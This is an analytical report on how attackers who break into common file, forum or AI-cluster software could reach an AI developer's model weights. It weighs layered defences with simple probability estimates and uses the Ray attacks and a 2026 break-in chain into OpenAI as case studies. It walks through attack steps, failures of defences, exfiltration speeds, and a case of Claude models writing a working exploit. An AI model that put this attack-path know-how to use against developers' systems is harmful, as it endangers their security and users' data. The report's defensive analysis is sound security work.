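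Ordinary companies could supply the data much sooner, because they run the same file-transfer servers and gateways as AI developers. A cyber insurer that asks its customers which products they expose and later pays their claims may already have most of it. With 1,000 insured companies in each group, one year of records would be more than enough to measure the effect of exposing fewer products.

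## Whether a break-in through common software leads to model weights

Even a developer that exposes few products will probably have a server broken into by a mass campaign eventually. The risk to its model weights depends on the defences between that server and the weights. With two defences that fail independently, the yearly risk could be well under 1%. A single flaw in a login system can undo much of that protection, and researchers found one at OpenAI in July 2026.

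### From the file server to the weights

Suppose a gang uses a zero-day in ShareDock, the invented file server, to install a web shell at an AI developer. The gang can now read whatever is on that server. To steal the weights, it would normally have to take several more steps.

| What the intruder has to do | Defence that should stop it | How the defence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find useful passwords or keys on the server | Keep none there that work elsewhere | Backup software runs under an administrator's account, as on many Exchange servers in 2021 |
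| Move to another machine | Divide the network so that the file server can't contact internal systems | Systems on both sides trust the same login |
| Take over the account of someone who works with the weights | Physical security keys, and accounts with only the access each job needs | The intruder hijacks a session after the employee has logged in |
| Make the system that holds the weights release them | A second person's approval, and interfaces with no command for copying | Someone has left another copy on a less protected machine |
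| Send terabytes of data out | A limit on outbound traffic | The limit is too generous, or nobody responds to the alarm |

At SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have zero-days, so the plan can't depend on the first server withstanding an attack. It also tells them to centralize the weights and restrict the interfaces to them. Centralizing the weights matters because RAND counts extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 methods of attack. Restricting the interfaces is possible because most users need only the model's answers. The machine that holds the weights can accept a question and return text without offering any way to copy the file.

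Anthropic described its own versions of these defences in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. A thief with one employee's account would still need someone else to approve the request.

The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure it considers more experimental. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice and cut the connection.

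Those speeds are invented. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" at the time and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. It was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so although it explained what the layers are, it gave little indication of how often each would fail.

### What the layers are worth

Take the developer from the earlier estimate, which has a 33% chance each year of losing a server to a mass campaign. Suppose that two independent layers protect its weights and that an intruder has a 10% chance of getting through each one. The yearly chance that someone reaches the weights is

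0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.3%

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one flaw opens both layers at once. The login system is an obvious candidate, because the network boundary and the approval system may both rely on it to identify people. The chance becomes

0.33 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 2%

The shared flaw makes the theft about six times as likely. Adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps, as the table shows for the numbers of layers RAND asks for.

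| Layers | Yearly chance if the layers are independent | Yearly chance with a 5% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 51 |
| 4 (SL4) | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 8 (SL5) | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 61 |

The 5% is the chance that the developer is wrong to call its layers independent. A developer that already has two good layers would probably gain more from looking for what they have in common than from building a third. For example, it could check whether the person who requests access to the weights and the person who approves it log in through the same system.

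The calculation also assumes that every intruder tries to reach the weights. Cl0p apparently didn't try to go further into its MOVEit victims' networks. If only one intruder in five tries, the 2% falls to about 0.4%.

### Two zero-days and fifty

The 10% failure rate depends heavily on who the intruder is. Simple arithmetic may explain why RAND treats an attacker with two zero-days so differently from one with 50.

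Suppose each zero-day has a 5% chance of working against a given layer. An intruder with two zero-days then has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.95^2) of getting through that layer, and an intruder with 50 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50). Their chances of getting through two layers are about 1% and 85%, respectively. Eight layers would stop the intruder with 50 zero-days only about half the time.

A gang running a mass campaign has usually used its best exploit to get in, but it may not need another to reach the weights. RAND's list of attack methods also includes cracking passwords, using exposed credentials and exploiting misconfigured systems. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect an organization from the others. A developer with very good defenses against zero-days could therefore still lose its weights if an attacker finds a password in a forgotten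 file.

### Ray: footholds on machines that run AI

An attacker who breaks into a mail or file-transfer server should still be several steps away from the weights. In the attacks on Ray, however, criminals who had apparently not chosen their victims broke directly into machines that ran AI models.

Ray is a free framework that divides AI work, such as training a model, among many machines. Its maker, Anyscale, says that Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it. Ray accepts jobs through a web dashboard without checking whether the sender has permission, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can run commands on the machines behind it.

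Security researchers reported the flaw to Anyscale in 2023. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but Anyscale disputes that it is a flaw, because the company designed Ray for closed networks and expects users to isolate it. Anyscale advised users on safe set-up instead of releasing a patch. Many vulnerability scanners ignore disputed flaws, so some users didn't know they were exposed.

Oligo Security, which uncovered the attacks in March 2024, found hundreds of hijacked clusters (groups of machines that work together). The earliest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, possibly before the flaw was public. Victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, also lists cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

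The attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that a thief can try to guess. Many of the clusters ran with full administrator rights, and Oligo Security found database passwords, private keys and access tokens for services such as Slack and OpenAI on them. The company says the attackers could have stolen models, but it doesn't document a case of it.

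*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave of attacks and reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet by November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. Some of these were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The new attackers used Ray's scheduling feature to run their program on every machine in a cluster, so they didn't need another exploit to spread.

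The attackers' scripts counted processors, checked for the graphics chips that AI models run on and searched for Amazon cloud keys. To avoid attention, the attackers used only about 60% of a machine's processing power. They also shut down rival gangs' mining programs. Lumelsky and Elbaz list data-theft tools among the software the attackers installed, so mining may not have been their only aim.

On a machine like this, an intruder has already completed most of the steps in the first table. If the only layer left is a limit on outbound traffic, and it fails 10% of the time, the chance of losing a model after a break-in is 10% instead of 1%. Intruders may have left many of these models alone simply because computing time was easier to turn into money. Oligo Security notes that renting one machine with the best chips could cost $858,480 a year.

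The Ray attacks are weaker evidence about the most valuable weights. A developer that met SL3 should never have left such a dashboard open to the internet, and there is no sign that attackers reached a leading developer's main models this way. But the attacks do show that software for running AI is now common enough to be a target itself, so a mass campaign can start there rather than in a business system such as payroll.

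### The OpenAI forum

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI's public help forum, which should have been well separated from anything valuable, and went on to reach the company's internal code store. They published their account in September as *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026).

The forum runs on Discourse, a popular forum program, and Discourse's maker hosts it for OpenAI. The forum used a decoder called libheif to process uploaded pictures in HEIF, a format that iPhones use. Libheif's developers had already corrected a memory flaw, but they hadn't documented the change as a security fix, and the forum still used a version with the flaw. A specially made picture let the researchers exploit the flaw and run their own code on the forum.

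The second flaw was in OpenAI's own login system, which people could use to sign in to the forum. It let whoever controlled the forum take over those users' ChatGPT accounts, and the victims didn't have to click on anything. One victim was an employee who had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code on GitHub.

| | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Forum | Ran code on it and gained administrator access |
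| ChatGPT accounts | Took over several employees' accounts |
| Internal code | Proposed one harmless change to the main repository, but did not read the source code |
| Slack and email | Said that they could in theory have reached these through connected accounts |
| Model weights | Reported no attempt to reach them |

The researchers stopped there, so their work doesn't establish whether the route led any closer to the weights. They got from the first discovery to the internal code in under 72 hours. By their timeline, they took control of the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 and had proposed the change by 15:30, so the part that matters most to a defender took at most ten and a half hours. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, about 14 hours after the researchers' first report.

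This was a targeted attack. The team had set out to study leading AI companies and picked the forum because it shared OpenAI's login. The team reported its findings through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws, but OpenAI says the programme explicitly excluded testing the forum. OpenAI paid $6,500 for the login flaw alone.

Even so, a criminal could have reused the first half of the attack on other victims. rootxharsh and colleagues traced the same decoder to Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise, among others. A gang with their exploit could have attacked every Discourse forum with the old decoder, including OpenAI's. The gang would then have had to notice that one of the forums was OpenAI's and find the login flaw, which existed only at OpenAI.

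Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, considers the login flaw the real failure, since the attackers could have used any other service with the same login just as well. The login flaw is a good example of the shared flaw in the calculation above. The forum and the code store were separate systems run by different companies, but both ultimately trusted an OpenAI account. The thieves who robbed suppliers in the MOVEit campaign got only files, but this supplier's server gave the attackers a way into the developer's own systems.

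The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4.8 struggled to write a reliable exploit for the decoder. Trent reports that its successor, Opus 5, produced a working one in about three hours, and that the team's whole investigation of the decoder across many products cost less than $3,000 in model use. That figure excludes the time of three skilled people, who chose the target and found the login flaw. Still, it suggests that giving one promising victim individual attention is becoming affordable for a gang.

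According to Trent, the team said that only one of the companies, Shopify, detected its work, even though it sent out thousands of malformed images and crashed some of the programs that processed them. That is worrying for a developer that relies on monitoring to catch an intruder between the first server and the weights.

### What a criminal does with a famous victim

Suppose the ShareDock gang, sorting through 1,000 victims, realizes that one of them builds leading AI models. The gang can demand money for the files it already has, sell its access, or try to get further into the developer's network.

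Extortion takes attackers the least work. By the rough figures given earlier for MOVEit, fewer than 3% of victims paid, perhaps $3.7 million each, so the average victim was worth at most about $110,000 to the gang. A famous developer might be worth more, but it could also refuse to pay, as most victims did.

Selling the foothold could bring in more, although nobody knows the price. Trent relays a commentator's guesses that the route into OpenAI would have sold for $6.5 million, 1,000 times the bounty, or even for $100 million. He doesn't defend either number, and there is no known sale to compare them with. He makes the more modest point that the access was worth much more than the bounty, and that a different team might not have reported what it found.

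A sale also changes who the attacker is. The buyer could be another gang or, as US prosecutors allege of some Chinese contractors' customers, a government. If an intelligence service bought the foothold, the developer would face an OC4 operation that began inside its network. SL3 defences could keep the original gang from stealing the weights but fail to stop the buyer. Under Anthropic's 2025 standard, an intrusion that had been in scope would be out of scope after such a sale.

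The developer may have little time to react. In 2026 Mandiant reported that attackers were handing off access in 22 seconds. That figure is for criminal break-ins in general, and access to an AI laboratory is unusual enough that finding a buyer would presumably take longer.

The gang's third option is to try to steal the weights itself. Suppose this costs $20,000, the invented price used earlier for individual attention. With two independent layers, the gang has a 1% chance of success, so the attempt pays off on average if the weights are worth more than $2 million to it. A 5% risk of a shared flaw raises that chance to about 6% and lowers the break-even value to about $340,000. Leading models cost far more than either figure to train, so the weights could easily be worth that much to someone.

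The gang would still need a buyer, and a clumsy attempt could alert the developer before the gang made any money. Layered defences make most attempts fail and give staff time to notice them, but they probably won't stop criminals from trying.

When the gang assigns people to one victim, it has in effect used the mass campaign to find a target. A developer that finds a web shell on its file server should therefore consider that it may have been singled out. The safer response is to rebuild the server, revoke every password and key that was on it, and check every system that accepts the same logins. Cl0p spent weeks going through stolen files in some campaigns, so a developer that does all this within a day or two has a good chance of finishing before anyone in the gang focuses on it.

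### Losses besides the weights

Source code is much easier to steal than weights because it is much smaller. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need 18 days to copy a two-terabyte model but only a little over two hours to copy 10 gigabytes of code. RAND cites a news report that the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft through what the company called "limited" access.

Permission systems may not help much either. Like many companies, OpenAI keeps code for many projects in a monorepo, a single large repository. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub can require reviews before anyone merges a change, but an account that can read one part of a repository can read all of it. Reviews might have stopped an intruder from altering OpenAI's products, but they wouldn't have stopped the intruder from reading the code. Erik Avakian, a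 former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that code with different security needs may not belong in the same repository.

Stolen code can also help someone who steals the weights later. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) to run the model. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is smaller and many more employees need to know it. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, but having the code would make that unnecessary.

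Stolen credentials can let an attacker tamper with a model as well as copy it. Some of the tokens on the hijacked Ray machines allowed the holder to replace models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, so anyone who later downloaded a replaced model would get the attacker's version. RAND's levels cover theft but not this kind of tampering, so a developer could meet its level and still distribute a corrupted model.

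User data was also at risk in the forum case. Before OpenAI fixed the flaw, an attacker could have taken over the ChatGPT account of anyone who signed in to the forum, employee or not. People tell chatbots a lot about their health, work and families, so a gang could have used those conversations for extortion without access to the weights. Anthropic says it protects customer data and other intellectual property under a broader security programme, separate from its standard for weights.

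### Evidence that would settle the question

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest cases are the Llama and Mistral leaks and the unfinished models exposed at Fireworks, and none is known to have started with mass exploitation of common software.

To learn more before a real theft happens, a developer could give a team of testers a web shell on its own file server, ask them to get as close to the weights as they can in a month, and record which defences stopped them. Anthropic already runs simulated attacks and hires outside testers. If developers published where each test started and how far the testers got, outsiders could replace the invented 10% and 5% with measured figures.

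That would take many tests. If a layer stopped all of 30 independent attempts, the developer could be about 95% confident that it fails less than 10% of the time. Testing two layers separately would take 60 attempts and reveal nothing about flaws that would let an intruder through both. It would take about 300 full attempts, all failing, to show directly that an intruder has less than a 1% chance of getting from the file server to the weights.

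No developer is likely to pay for 300 month-long tests, though AI agents might make shorter ones cheap enough to run every week. Developers could also pool their results if their tests started from similar servers and the testers had similar tools. Even a few full attempts would be worthwhile, because a developer needs to find a shared flaw as serious as the one in OpenAI's login system only once to fix it.
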